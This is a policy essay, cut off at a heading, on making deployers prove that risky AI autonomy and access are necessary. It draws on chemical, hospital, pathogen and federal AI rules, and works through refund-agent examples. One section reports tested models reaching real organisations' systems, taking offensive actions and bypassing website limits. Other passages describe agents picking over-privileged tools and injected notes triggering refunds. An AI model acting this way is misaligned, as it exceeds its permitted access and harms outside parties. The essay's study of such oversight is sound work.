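In 2016 the European Commission authorised two lead-based pigments for paints and plastics, but only where lead-free products did not perform well enough. Sweden challenged the decision, arguing that alternatives had been on the market for years. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16), the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019. It held that the applicant has to prove that there are no alternatives, and that any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. The Commission's condition weakened its case, because the condition would have been unnecessary if the Commission had established that no alternatives existed.

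The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2021, and in 2022 the Commission refused DCL Corporation an authorisation for the same pigments (European Commission, *REACH Authorisation Decisions*, 2026). In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled a second authorisation, for chromium trioxide, because the information on risk and alternatives was insufficient.

REACH put the burden of proof on applicants from the start, but for years the Commission made up for gaps in weak applications by adding conditions. It told the Ombudsman that it "no longer" does so where the gap should have led to refusal. A law that requires proof of necessity could achieve the same result sooner by barring officials from using conditions to make up for missing proof.

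#### The applicant's incentives

A firm that has to look for an alternative weakens its own case if it finds one, and it also supplies most of the figures. In *Lost at SEA*, ChemSec, a group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, cites ECHA's review of the first 100 opinions, in which applicants had overestimated the benefits to society in 75 per cent of cases. ChemSec adds that the analyses often leave out the losses to companies that make safer substitutes.

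ECHA estimates that the continued use of carcinogens and substances that harm reproduction is worth €8.7 billion a year, against health risks of €0.5 billion. Even if the true benefits were half as large, they would be almost nine times the risks. But these are totals for all uses, and the risks of some individual uses could still exceed their benefits. *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation*, by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, therefore recommends keeping authorisation but dropping the socio-economic analysis in its present form, and considering effects on society as part of a broader analysis of alternatives.

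The wording of the purpose also matters here. The European Commission (2026) authorised a plating process for coffee machines and bathroom fittings until July 2030 because it found no suitable alternative. The official summary describes the use as creating a durable "chromium decorative surface". No other finish can provide a chromium surface. If the stated purpose had been a coffee machine that looks good and doesn't scratch, the Commission would have had to consider painted plastic and steel.

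#### Firms that switched without applying

Approvals are only part of the record, because many firms never applied. By June 2025 ECHA had received no applications for 27 of the 59 substances on the list. ECHA has treated the lack of applications as a sign that firms switched to alternatives or stopped using the substance, but there would also be no applications for a substance that nobody in the EU was using in the first place.

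Better evidence comes from ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process* (2021), which used Swedish records on 97 hazardous substances from 1992 to 2016. The Commission had put 36 of them on the authorisation list, and the rest were only candidates for it. ECHA weighted the candidates so that their average volume matched that of the listed substances before listing, then compared the two groups afterwards. ECHA estimated that listing reduced volumes by about 41 per cent on average. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 64 per cent, so listing probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain. ECHA also warns that Sweden may not be typical of the EU.

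Firms that did apply also asked for less over time. The first 24 authorisations to come up for review had covered 19,000 tonnes a year, but the firms then asked for only about 600, a fall of 97 per cent. Some may have requested more than they needed the first time. Still, the expiry dates made them reconsider. ECHA's committees had recommended review periods on average 2.7 years shorter than applicants wanted.

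Companies that ECHA surveyed for its *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* rated restriction, meaning a direct ban or limit, as the most effective reason to switch, followed by authorisation.

#### Too many applicants and an abandoned reform

Hexavalent chromium compounds account for 55 per cent of the uses applied for. Manufacturers use them on aircraft, cars, packaging and taps. There were far more applications than the Commission had predicted. Some suppliers applied on behalf of all their customers, which saved work but made it hard to describe what happened at each plant.

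In April 2025 ECHA proposed to replace individual applications for these chromium compounds with a ban that exempts six categories of use. Firms in those categories would not have to apply, but would have to meet fixed limits on workers' exposure and emissions. In 2026 the Commission extended many existing chromium authorisations to July 2030 in a single decision, according to CDX Regulatory News. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it had become more cautious about adding substances to the authorisation list, because authorisation was too burdensome for widely used ones.

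In 2020 the Commission promised a full revision of REACH. One idea was to allow the most harmful substances only for "essential" uses, meaning uses that are necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and have no acceptable alternative. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no revision. The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* reports that Roswall said the timing was wrong for an industry facing high energy costs and Asian competition. Changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be under consideration, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

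Two campaign groups, EEB and HEAL (2026), asked in June for other measures to make up for the loss. Technical amendments to the law's annexes remain possible, but by September it was unclear which ones the Commission would pursue, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026).

### Hospitals in the United States

Under a certificate-of-need law, a health care provider needs a state agency's approval to open or expand a facility or to buy certain equipment. New York began restricting hospital construction this way in 1964, and in the 1970s Congress pressed other states to follow. At the time, insurers generally paid hospitals whatever their services cost, so hospitals had little reason to avoid wasteful building. Congress dropped the policy in 1986, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still had such laws in January 2024.

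These laws concern a community's need for more capacity, so an applicant does not have to look for a less risky way to treat patients. But they provide the longest record of officials deciding whether a private firm's plan is necessary.

#### Approvals, costs and competitors

*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites a study of seven states, which approved between 78 and 94 per cent of certificate-of-need applications. West Virginia had the lowest approval rate, although it denied only 4 per cent of applications. Applicants withdrew another 17 per cent because competitors opposed them.

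Only six of the 38 states with these or similar rules prevent outsiders from intervening in an application. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by asking for one in writing. In Kentucky, any affected resident can request a hearing, and existing providers have a reason to do so because the applicant would compete with them.

The Kentucky figures cover 262 applications from January 2019 to May 2023. Existing providers filed 76 per cent of them, and more than 60 per cent of those qualified for a quick review that did not require proof of need. So at least 45 per cent of all applications could proceed without that proof. Kentucky denied about 4 per cent of applications in the quick review. In the full review, it denied 16 per cent of unopposed applications and 57 per cent of opposed ones. Unopposed applicants waited 5.4 months on average for a decision, and opposed applicants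 waited 10.2 months.

Opposition may not have caused all of that difference, since competitors probably fight the applications that threaten them most, and some of those applications may also be weak. But an objection costs the objector little compared with what a delay costs the applicant. Application fees start at $100 in some states and have no upper limit in others. One consulting firm in North Carolina charged at least $27,000 to help with an application and hearing, and up to $300,000 for appeals alone.

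#### Effects on entry, spending and quality

Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, reviewed 90 articles and found mixed results. For hospitals, they thought the weight of the evidence pointed to no effect on total health spending. Three studies found that the laws reduced deaths, five found no effect and three found an increase. Nearly all of these studies looked at heart surgery. Nine studies found favourable effects on access to care, two found no effect and sixteen found unfavourable effects. Conover and Bailey estimated that the laws' costs exceed their benefits by 8 per cent, or $302 million a year, but called their estimates "quite uncertain".

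Courtemanche and Garuccio find that the laws reduce the number of competing facilities in most cases, so each hospital performs more operations. There is little evidence that prices and profits rise as a result, though economists would expect them to. One reason may be that the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding. Another is that hospitals have to negotiate prices with insurers or accept what the government pays.

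Their findings on quality depend on the type of care. For procedures that only hospitals perform, such as heart surgery, most studies find no effect or harm. For outpatient surgery and hospice care, most estimates are favourable, possibly because the review screens out new clinics that lack basic safeguards, such as a way to get patients to a hospital in an emergency. If that explanation is right, a state could keep the benefit by checking safety without requiring proof of need.

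The Kentucky Hospital Association, which represents existing hospitals, funded this review. Its milder conclusions therefore deserve some caution, although it also reports results unwelcome to hospitals. Both reviews depend on weak data. States with these laws differ from other states in many ways, and few states have changed their laws in comparable ways, so researchers struggle to isolate the laws' effect. A legislature that requires deployers to prove that risky AI is necessary could help researchers by starting the requirement at different times for similar classes of system.

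### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses to find out whether the viruses could spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services, which required projects to meet eight criteria. One was that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" of answering the same question with less risk. This criterion is the strict, "equally effective" form of the third question in a necessity burden.

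The criterion rarely applied. The funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which proposals fell under the framework and sent only those to a departmental committee. By January 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects and cleared at least two, both bird flu studies that the pause had halted. The committee's reasoning was mostly confidential, and three cases are too few to measure what the criterion achieved.

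The number was so low because the framework covered only research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2023 that the framework set no standard for what researchers and agencies should reasonably anticipate.

For example, NIH decided beforehand that the framework did not apply to work it funded on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because nobody had shown that those viruses infect people. Under NIH's reading of the definition, the researchers never had to show that a safer method would fail. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original.

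A broader policy, published in May 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025, made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky projects. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. By then NIH, which had sent three projects to review in five years, had suspended dozens of studies, largely because the government had changed which research counted as dangerous.

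### The US government's own use of AI

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, on how federal agencies should use AI. For uses that affect people's rights or safety, an agency had to write an impact assessment setting out the purpose and expected benefit. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The memo also called on agencies to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies.

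Of the four schemes, this is the closest to a requirement to prove that AI is necessary, but it had weaknesses. The comparison with other means appeared only in a sentence about benefits that an agency could not quantify, so an agency with good figures could argue that it did not have to make the comparison. Each agency judged its own case, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously impede important work. National security systems were exempt.

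Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. That month they listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed roughly one in seven as affecting rights or safety. They had obtained extensions of up to a year for many of these. The inventory form included a question about whether the agency had completed an impact assessment, but agencies did not have to publish how AI had compared with the alternatives. The public therefore cannot tell how many systems, if any, failed the comparison.

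In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which aims to speed up adoption. An agency that had obtained a one-year extension never had to comply with the original version. The new memo uses a single category, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies another year to put its safeguards in place. Agencies must still assess the AI's purpose and expected benefit, and must now also analyze its costs, get an independent review within the agency and have an official sign to accept the risk. That official is answerable for the decision but can sign without proof that a less risky method would fail.

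The 2024 rule did not last long enough for anyone to study its effects properly. It does not seem to have slowed the adoption of AI. The Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses at eleven agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024.

### What would carry over to AI

#### Approval of nearly every application

Officials would probably approve most AI deployments too. A refusal hurts an identifiable company that can sue, while the people who would bear the risk often don't know about the application. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it feared legal challenges if it refused applicants the expert committees had supported. Large AI companies can afford to bring such challenges.

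A high approval rate does not prove that a rule has failed, because some firms may stop without applying. Suppose 100 firms let AI agents write to live billing systems, and a new rule makes them prove that they need to. If 60 firms give up the access, 40 apply and the regulator approves 38, the approval rate is 95 per cent and 62 firms have stopped. If all 100 apply and the regulator approves 95, the rate is the same but only five have stopped. To tell these outcomes apart, the regulator has to count the systems in use before it announces the rule.

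Delay may do more damage than leniency. Slow decisions help the applicant under REACH, who can keep using the substance in the meantime, but help the applicant's competitors under certificate-of-need laws. In the 14.5 months that the Commission took to draft a decision, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model. If use could continue during the review, the decision would often come too late to matter. If use had to wait, useful systems would be obsolete before anyone could use them. Letting the agent run with read-only access during the review would reduce both problems. Because a plating bath either contains chromium or doesn't, chemical firms seldom have a similar intermediate option.

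#### Protection of established firms

The fixed cost of applying falls hardest on small firms. A €200,000 application would take 20 per cent of yearly revenue at a start-up that brings in €1 million, but 0.2 per cent at a firm that brings in €100 million.

A necessity burden would also give established AI vendors grounds to object to new products, because their existing products may be the less risky alternative. If a start-up wants to deploy an agent that settles insurance claims, the maker of an older system could tell the regulator that its product does the same job with a person approving each payment. That could be true, and the start-up has no reason to supply such evidence itself. Too little evidence of this kind is available under REACH. But competitors can also have too much power over the procedure, as they did in Kentucky. A sensible compromise would let a competitor submit test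 results for its own product, but not force a hearing or extend the deadline.

AI incumbents may not gain as much from such rules as existing hospitals do. A new hospital has to be near its patients, so a refusal keeps it out of the local market. A software firm can often start in another country, or with a use that needs no approval, then return with evidence that its product works.

#### Staying out of scope

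A requirement to prove need would probably be easier to avoid with AI than in any of the four schemes except perhaps pathogen research. An inspector can test for a listed chemical because its identity is fixed, but an AI agent's powers are spread across its model, its permissions and the tools it can call, and a firm can rearrange these in an afternoon. For example, if a firm had to prove need for an agent that issues refunds, it could have the agent write the refund order and a script carry it out automatically.

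Scope also depends on who classifies the system. NIH and the federal agencies using AI each decided whether the stricter rule applied to projects they were funding or running. A deployer classifying its own agent would have the same conflict of interest. A published list of permissions would leave the deployer less room for judgement than a phrase such as "reasonably anticipated", but the list would need a catch-all for other arrangements with the same effect. ECHA took a similar precaution in its proposed chromium ban. It included barium chromate, which was not on the authorisation list, because firms might otherwise have switched to it.

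A developer could apply once on behalf of thousands of customers, as the chromium suppliers did, but it would know little about what each customer needs. The developer could show what the model can do and which safeguards work, while each deployer would still have to show why its own use requires the risky feature.

#### Switching before anyone applies

The most encouraging result in these records is the fall in the use of listed chemicals in Sweden. Firms had long warning, since applications are due 18 months before the sunset date, and applying was expensive enough that switching was often the better choice. Some also had a usable substitute. The expense of applying therefore explains part of the fall, and a regulator that made applications very cheap might get more of them and less switching.

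AI deployers could respond faster than plating companies, which may need new equipment and years of testing to replace chromium. The owner of the ledger agent could remove its write access by changing a setting. But the change may not last, because it is so easy to reverse. A plating company that has rebuilt its plant is unlikely to go back to chromium, whereas a company under pressure to close its books could restore write access in a minute. Nobody outside the company would notice unless it had to keep records of its agents' permissions.

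## Justifying an agent's autonomy and access

Agents are better suited to a necessity burden than the models they run on. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, but the deployer of an agent usually has one task in mind, such as paying refunds, and has to choose the agent's tools and permissions before it can do anything. An official can check whether the task requires each of them. A company can also remove an agent's write access in a minute without changing the rest of the agent, though it can restore that access just as quickly.

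### What a deployer can set separately

For a refund agent, the deployer decides:

- when the agent must stop for a person
- which tools it can use, such as the order database and the payment system
- what it may do with each tool, for example refund a purchase but not pay a new account
- how much it may spend, and how many actions it may take, in an hour or a day

The deployer can tighten any one of these and leave the others alone, for example by adding a spending ceiling to the ledger agent.

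Security engineers have long followed a principle of "least privilege", under which a person or program should have only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five points: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has chosen, what goes into the request (such as the recipient and the amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent passes to a sub-agent. Applying least privilege this way is close to the third question of a necessity burden, except that usually nobody outside the company checks the answer.

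Companies often ignore the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a security vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Those figures cover ordinary software as well as agents, but the temptation to grant too much access is greater with agents. They are valuable because they can handle situations that nobody planned for, so developers tend to give them broad access at the start. A deployer that had to justify each permission could probably give up many of them without affecting the agent's normal work, because it could check its logs for permissions the agent never used. It would have to argue separately for any unused permission that it keeps for emergencies.

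### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, which for a refund agent might look like this:

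| Level | User's role | How the refund agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the claim but asks the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or when a refund needs sign-off |
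| 5 | Observer | The agent pays every refund itself, and the clerk can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A government agency, non-profit or company would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would also run its own tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

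An official would learn from a certificate exactly how much autonomy the deployer has to justify, but not whether the deployer needs that much. To rate an agent, Feng and colleagues suggest first running it on test tasks with no help. If it falls short of the required success rate, a standby user gives it approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The procedure therefore stops at the highest level of autonomy at which the agent works. A necessity test should start from the other end, with the clerk doing most of the work, and stop at the lowest level that serves the purpose within a reasonable time and cost. A good agent might succeed at every level from 2 to 5, in which case the first procedure would stop at 5 and the necessity test at 2.

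Feng and colleagues doubt that level 5 is usually worth its risks, but they say it could be justified when the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. A deployer required to prove necessity could make either argument, and an official could test both. Testing the first would require a trial that compares results with and without human intervention, and testing the second would require proof that the environment is closed.

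### What an agent can do and what it may do

The oil company ExxonMobil rates agents in a similar way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that first rates an agent's technical capability from 1 to 5. This rating limits the agent's permitted autonomy, which has its own five levels. Reviewers then lower the permitted level if they judge the risk unacceptable.

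The company keeps both of the agents they describe one level below the ceiling. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other systems, so a person supervises it and approves the important steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because a mistake with underground equipment can be dangerous and impossible to undo.

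These decisions show that a large company can separate what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. But ExxonMobil's procedure tests whether the risk is acceptable, not whether the autonomy is needed. Zheng and colleagues say that the data agent would also be viable one level lower, where it would recommend repairs and staff would carry them out. ExxonMobil is currently free to choose either level, but under a necessity burden it would have to show what the extra autonomy achieves, for example how much longer the gaps last when staff make the repairs.

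*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a separate five-level scale for an agent's reach. At level 3, an agent can read outside sources but change nothing. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. A refund agent is at level 5 even if a clerk approves every refund, because approval does not make a payment easier to reverse.

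They also list ways to move an agent down either scale, and an official could put each of them to an applicant as a less risky alternative:

- A *checkpoint* makes the agent stop for a person at a fixed step.
- *Escalation* makes it stop only when it is unsure.
- *Tool provisioning* gives it only the tools that the task requires.
- *Tool fencing* builds limits into the tool, so that the payment system rejects a refund larger than the purchase even if the agent requests one.
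- *Write staging* holds a change as a draft before it takes effect. A retailer that held refunds for a day could cancel a bad batch without having a clerk approve each one.

These scales number their levels differently. Approval by a person is level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but level 3 on ExxonMobil's, so a rule should state what the person must do instead of citing a level.

### An invented refund agent

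The figures in this example are invented. A retailer's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, and 0.5 per cent of them are wrong. Each wrong refund costs $80, so the 50 errors cost $4,000 a month. The retailer wants to run the agent without human review. A clerk could check refunds before the money goes out, at $1.50 each, and would prevent 90 per cent of the loss from those checked.

Half the loss comes from 500 refunds that the retailer can identify in advance, for instance because the customer's account is new.

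| Refunds reviewed | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Cost divided by loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest 500 | $750 | $1,800 | 0.4 |
| The other 9,500 | $14,250 | $1,800 | 7.9 |

Reviewing the riskiest 500 refunds saves more than it costs, so the retailer has no argument for leaving them to the agent. Reviewing the rest costs about 7.9 times as much as it saves. Under the test of gross disproportion, the retailer must still review them if the factor is 10. If the factor is 3, the retailer has justified full autonomy for these refunds, which make up 95 per cent of the total.

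The official has to look at the two groups separately. Reviewing all 10,000 refunds costs $15,000 and saves $3,600, so the cost is about 4.2 times the saving. If the only choice were between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, the retailer could skip even the 500 checks that pay for themselves under a factor of 3. Under a factor of 5, it would have to review everything, although the second group on its own does not justify the expense.

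The rule can also take the form of an error rate. If *c* is the cost of a check, *L* the loss from an error, *r* the share of the loss that a check prevents and *F* the disproportion factor, a person must check any group of refunds whose error rate is above

c / (F × r × L)

With these figures, the threshold is about 0.7 per cent for a factor of 3 and 0.2 per cent for a factor of 10. The error rate is 5 per cent for the riskiest 500 refunds and about 0.26 per cent for the rest.

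#### What the figures leave out

The calculation covers only routine errors. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each month that a fault or a fraudster makes the agent pay out $500,000 in one night. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, more than that from all the routine errors combined. A limit of $50,000 a day would cut this expected loss to $500 a month if the retailer noticed the problem within a day, and would cost almost nothing. An official who looked only at the monthly error rate would miss the value of this limit, which is the most valuable safeguard.

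The figures also assume that clerks stay alert. In the larger group, only one refund in 380 is wrong, so a clerk could approve everything without reading it and almost always be right. If clerks caught half the loss instead of 90 per cent, reviewing this group would cost more than 14 times what it saved, so the retailer would not have to do it even with a factor of 10. The retailer could measure how alert clerks are by slipping in refunds it knows are wrong.

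Finally, the case for a factor of 10 depends on who loses the $80. If the retailer overpays, it bears the loss itself, so it already has a reason to make the checks that save money. The factor is easier to defend if customers bear the loss, for example because the agent sends their money to somebody else.

### How much autonomy people use and want

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of how customers used its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, its programming agent, usually worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. The longest 0.1 per cent of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,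 in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80 per cent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overstate human involvement. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and fix.

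Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the refund example supports it. A milder rule might still be workable. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, as Anthropic's figures indicate, a deployer could have a person approve all of those and let the rest go ahead. The deployer would still need a spending limit, since each of the ledger agent's 15,000 calls was trivial by itself.

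Most developers seem to want to keep the final say. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale of autonomy. In the median answer, AI could produce the work, but it took effect only after the developer approved it. About 74 per cent of answers allowed that much autonomy or less. Another 10 per cent let AI go ahead unless the developer objected, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. Developers allowed the least autonomy in design, planning, mentoring and communication, and the most in testing and security checks.

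The answers came from a larger survey in July 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. However, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in that survey wanted limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly handle, so better models may not change their minds. The developers also wanted explicit limits on an agent's authority and access. They all worked for one company that strongly encourages the use of AI, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

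Neither the usage data nor the survey measures need. Developers may keep doing a task themselves because they enjoy it, or switch off approvals because they find them tedious. But many people evidently use agents with approval steps, so a deployer that claims nobody would use one should have to produce its own evidence.

### Whether a smaller model would do

A deployer can also change the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models are good enough for most of the work agents do. It counts a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, as most models with under 10 billion parameters could in 2025. Agents spend much of their time on narrow, repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted command, and a small model trained for one such job can do it well. The paper estimates that small models could reliably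 handle about 40, 60 and 70 per cent of the model calls in three open-source agents.

Those percentages are the authors' judgements about each agent's work, which they did not test by replacing the models. They work for the chip maker Nvidia, which makes some of the small models that the paper cites as evidence. But Nvidia also has an interest in large models, since it sells the chips that run the largest ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise recommends using small models by default, but keeping large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements.

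The most useful part of the Nvidia paper for a rule requiring deployers to prove necessity is its method for replacing large models with small ones. The deployer records the agent's calls to its model, groups them into recurring jobs, and trains a small model for each job. If the deployer then compared the small models' results with the large model's, an official could see which jobs still need the large one.

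But a smaller model is not always less risky. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task could be done with any of six tools, three with limited access and three with more access than the task needed. Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks. Two small models were among the worst, at 64.9 and 55.9 per cent, while three larger ones stayed below 10 per cent.

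The problem got worse when the researchers made the limited tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in another 35 after trying two. Agents may therefore use spare permissions just when something has already gone wrong, as when the ledger agent's formatting tool failed.

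An official who made a deployer switch to a smaller model but left the agent's tools alone could therefore increase the risk. It is usually better to start by removing tools the task does not require, because no model can misuse a tool it does not have. If the agent needs tools with different levels of authority, labelling each tool with its level can help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that such labels reduced needless escalation in every model where it occurred at a measurable rate.

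### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access.

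Nobody had decided that these agents needed the internet. An application to run the tests would have described a closed environment, and an official might well have approved full autonomy for that reason. A requirement to prove necessity would have prevented the incidents only if the company also had to prove that the agents' actual access matched the application, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before starting the tests.

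In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because they kept to the exercises and did not hide what they had done. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A deployer therefore cannot count on an agent to stop when a barrier turns out to be missing.

The October incidents raise more directly the question of whether an agent needs live web access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The evaluations may never have needed live access if they can continue without it, but the suspension does not prove this. A company may give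 up something useful for a while after an accident, and an agent may behave differently on a saved copy of a website than on the real one.

Under a necessity burden, Anthropic would have had to say before the tests which evaluations required live websites, which could use copies, and whether any required the agent to submit forms. Permission to read a page is separate from permission to submit a form, and many tests may need only the first.

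### Cases that are harder to judge

#### Autonomy as the product

Under the drafting rules in the third section, "working without people" cannot be the purpose of an agent, even if the vendor objects that customers buy it so that nobody has to watch it. The official still counts the time and labour saved when comparing the alternatives, and a partial check often preserves most of that saving, as it does for the refund agent.

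The objection is stronger for long tasks. In Anthropic's data, people seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. If an agent takes 2,000 steps to rewrite a program, approving them at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 16 hours. A reasonable alternative would be to let the agent work on a copy and have a person test the result before it replaces the original.

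#### Permissions that grow after approval

Users can turn off a safeguard that an official relied on. Claude Code makes users approve each action unless they change the settings, and experienced users often do. If approvals prevent 90 per cent of the harm in sessions where they are on, but users turn them off in 40 per cent of equally risky sessions, approvals prevent only 54 per cent of the harm overall. An official should therefore judge an agent by the most permissive setting that its users can choose. A deployer that wants credit for an approval step can make it impossible to switch off.

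Deployers change their agents too. Under Feng and colleagues' renewal rule, a company that added a tool every week would need 52 renewals a year. It would be more practical to approve a range of changes in advance, such as adding tools that only read public information, and require a new application for any other change.

#### Agents that combine

Permissions that are harmless in each agent alone can be dangerous in combination. A retailer's chat agent may be unable to issue refunds, but if it can write "manager has approved" in a customer's notes and the refund agent reads those notes, it can trigger a refund. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, therefore argues that a company should consider both an agent's own permissions and what it can do through other agents it can influence.

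Parisel's method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps only links that span enough of the company. The distance between two resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit containing both, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. The customer notes belong to customer service and the payment records to finance, so only the company as a whole contains both, and D is 0. If F is 1.5, the distance is 0.75. Two resources within customer service would have a D of 1 and a distance of about 0.19. A company that set its threshold at 0.5 would keep the link between the chat agent and the refund agent, and the chat agent would count as able to pay refunds.

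A link shows only that influence is possible, and the company chooses the threshold itself. The number of possible links also grows quickly, to 380 for 20 agents. An official could ask the deployer to justify only the links that lead to payments or other irreversible actions. ExxonMobil has a simpler approach and rates a group of agents as one system. Its data agent consists of several agents that each have a capability rating of 3, but together they rate 4. Neither approach works well when the agents belong to different companies, because nobody can see all the permissions.

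#### Personal agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats an agent's generality, the range of tasks it can handle, as a separate dimension from its autonomy. A more general agent's stated purpose rules out fewer permissions. If a personal agent that can book flights and dispute bills has the purpose "to do whatever the user asks", almost any permission counts as necessary.

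The test can apply to each request instead. The agent would have no standing access to the user's bank account. When the user asked for a flight, the agent would get permission to pay one airline up to a set amount, and the permission would end with the booking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a system called PAuth that works out such permissions from the user's words. The paper warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could contain requests for more than the user meant to allow. The agent may also discover halfway through that it needs something else, such as the user's passport details. It would then have to ask for permission again, and a user who gets thirty permission requests a day will soon stop reading them.

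The deployer would then have to prove need only for the access the agent always has. Reading the user's calendar might qualify, but unlimited authority to spend the user's money probably would not. If nobody else's money is at stake, there is a good case for letting users accept that risk, up to a limit. They cannot accept risks on behalf of the people their agents email or the owners of websites where their agents fill in forms.

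## Justifying the release of a frontier model

People use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to rewrite software, analyse companies' accounts and design electronic devices. A necessity burden requires the developer to name a purpose, and no specific purpose covers all of these uses. If Anthropic named "useful work of any kind", every capability would serve it and no weaker model would do as well. If it named one task, such as analysing accounts, a weaker model might be enough, in which case Anthropic could not justify the release. The burden falls mainly on the developer here, because the developer decides who gets the model and in what form.

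### Four ways to narrow the question

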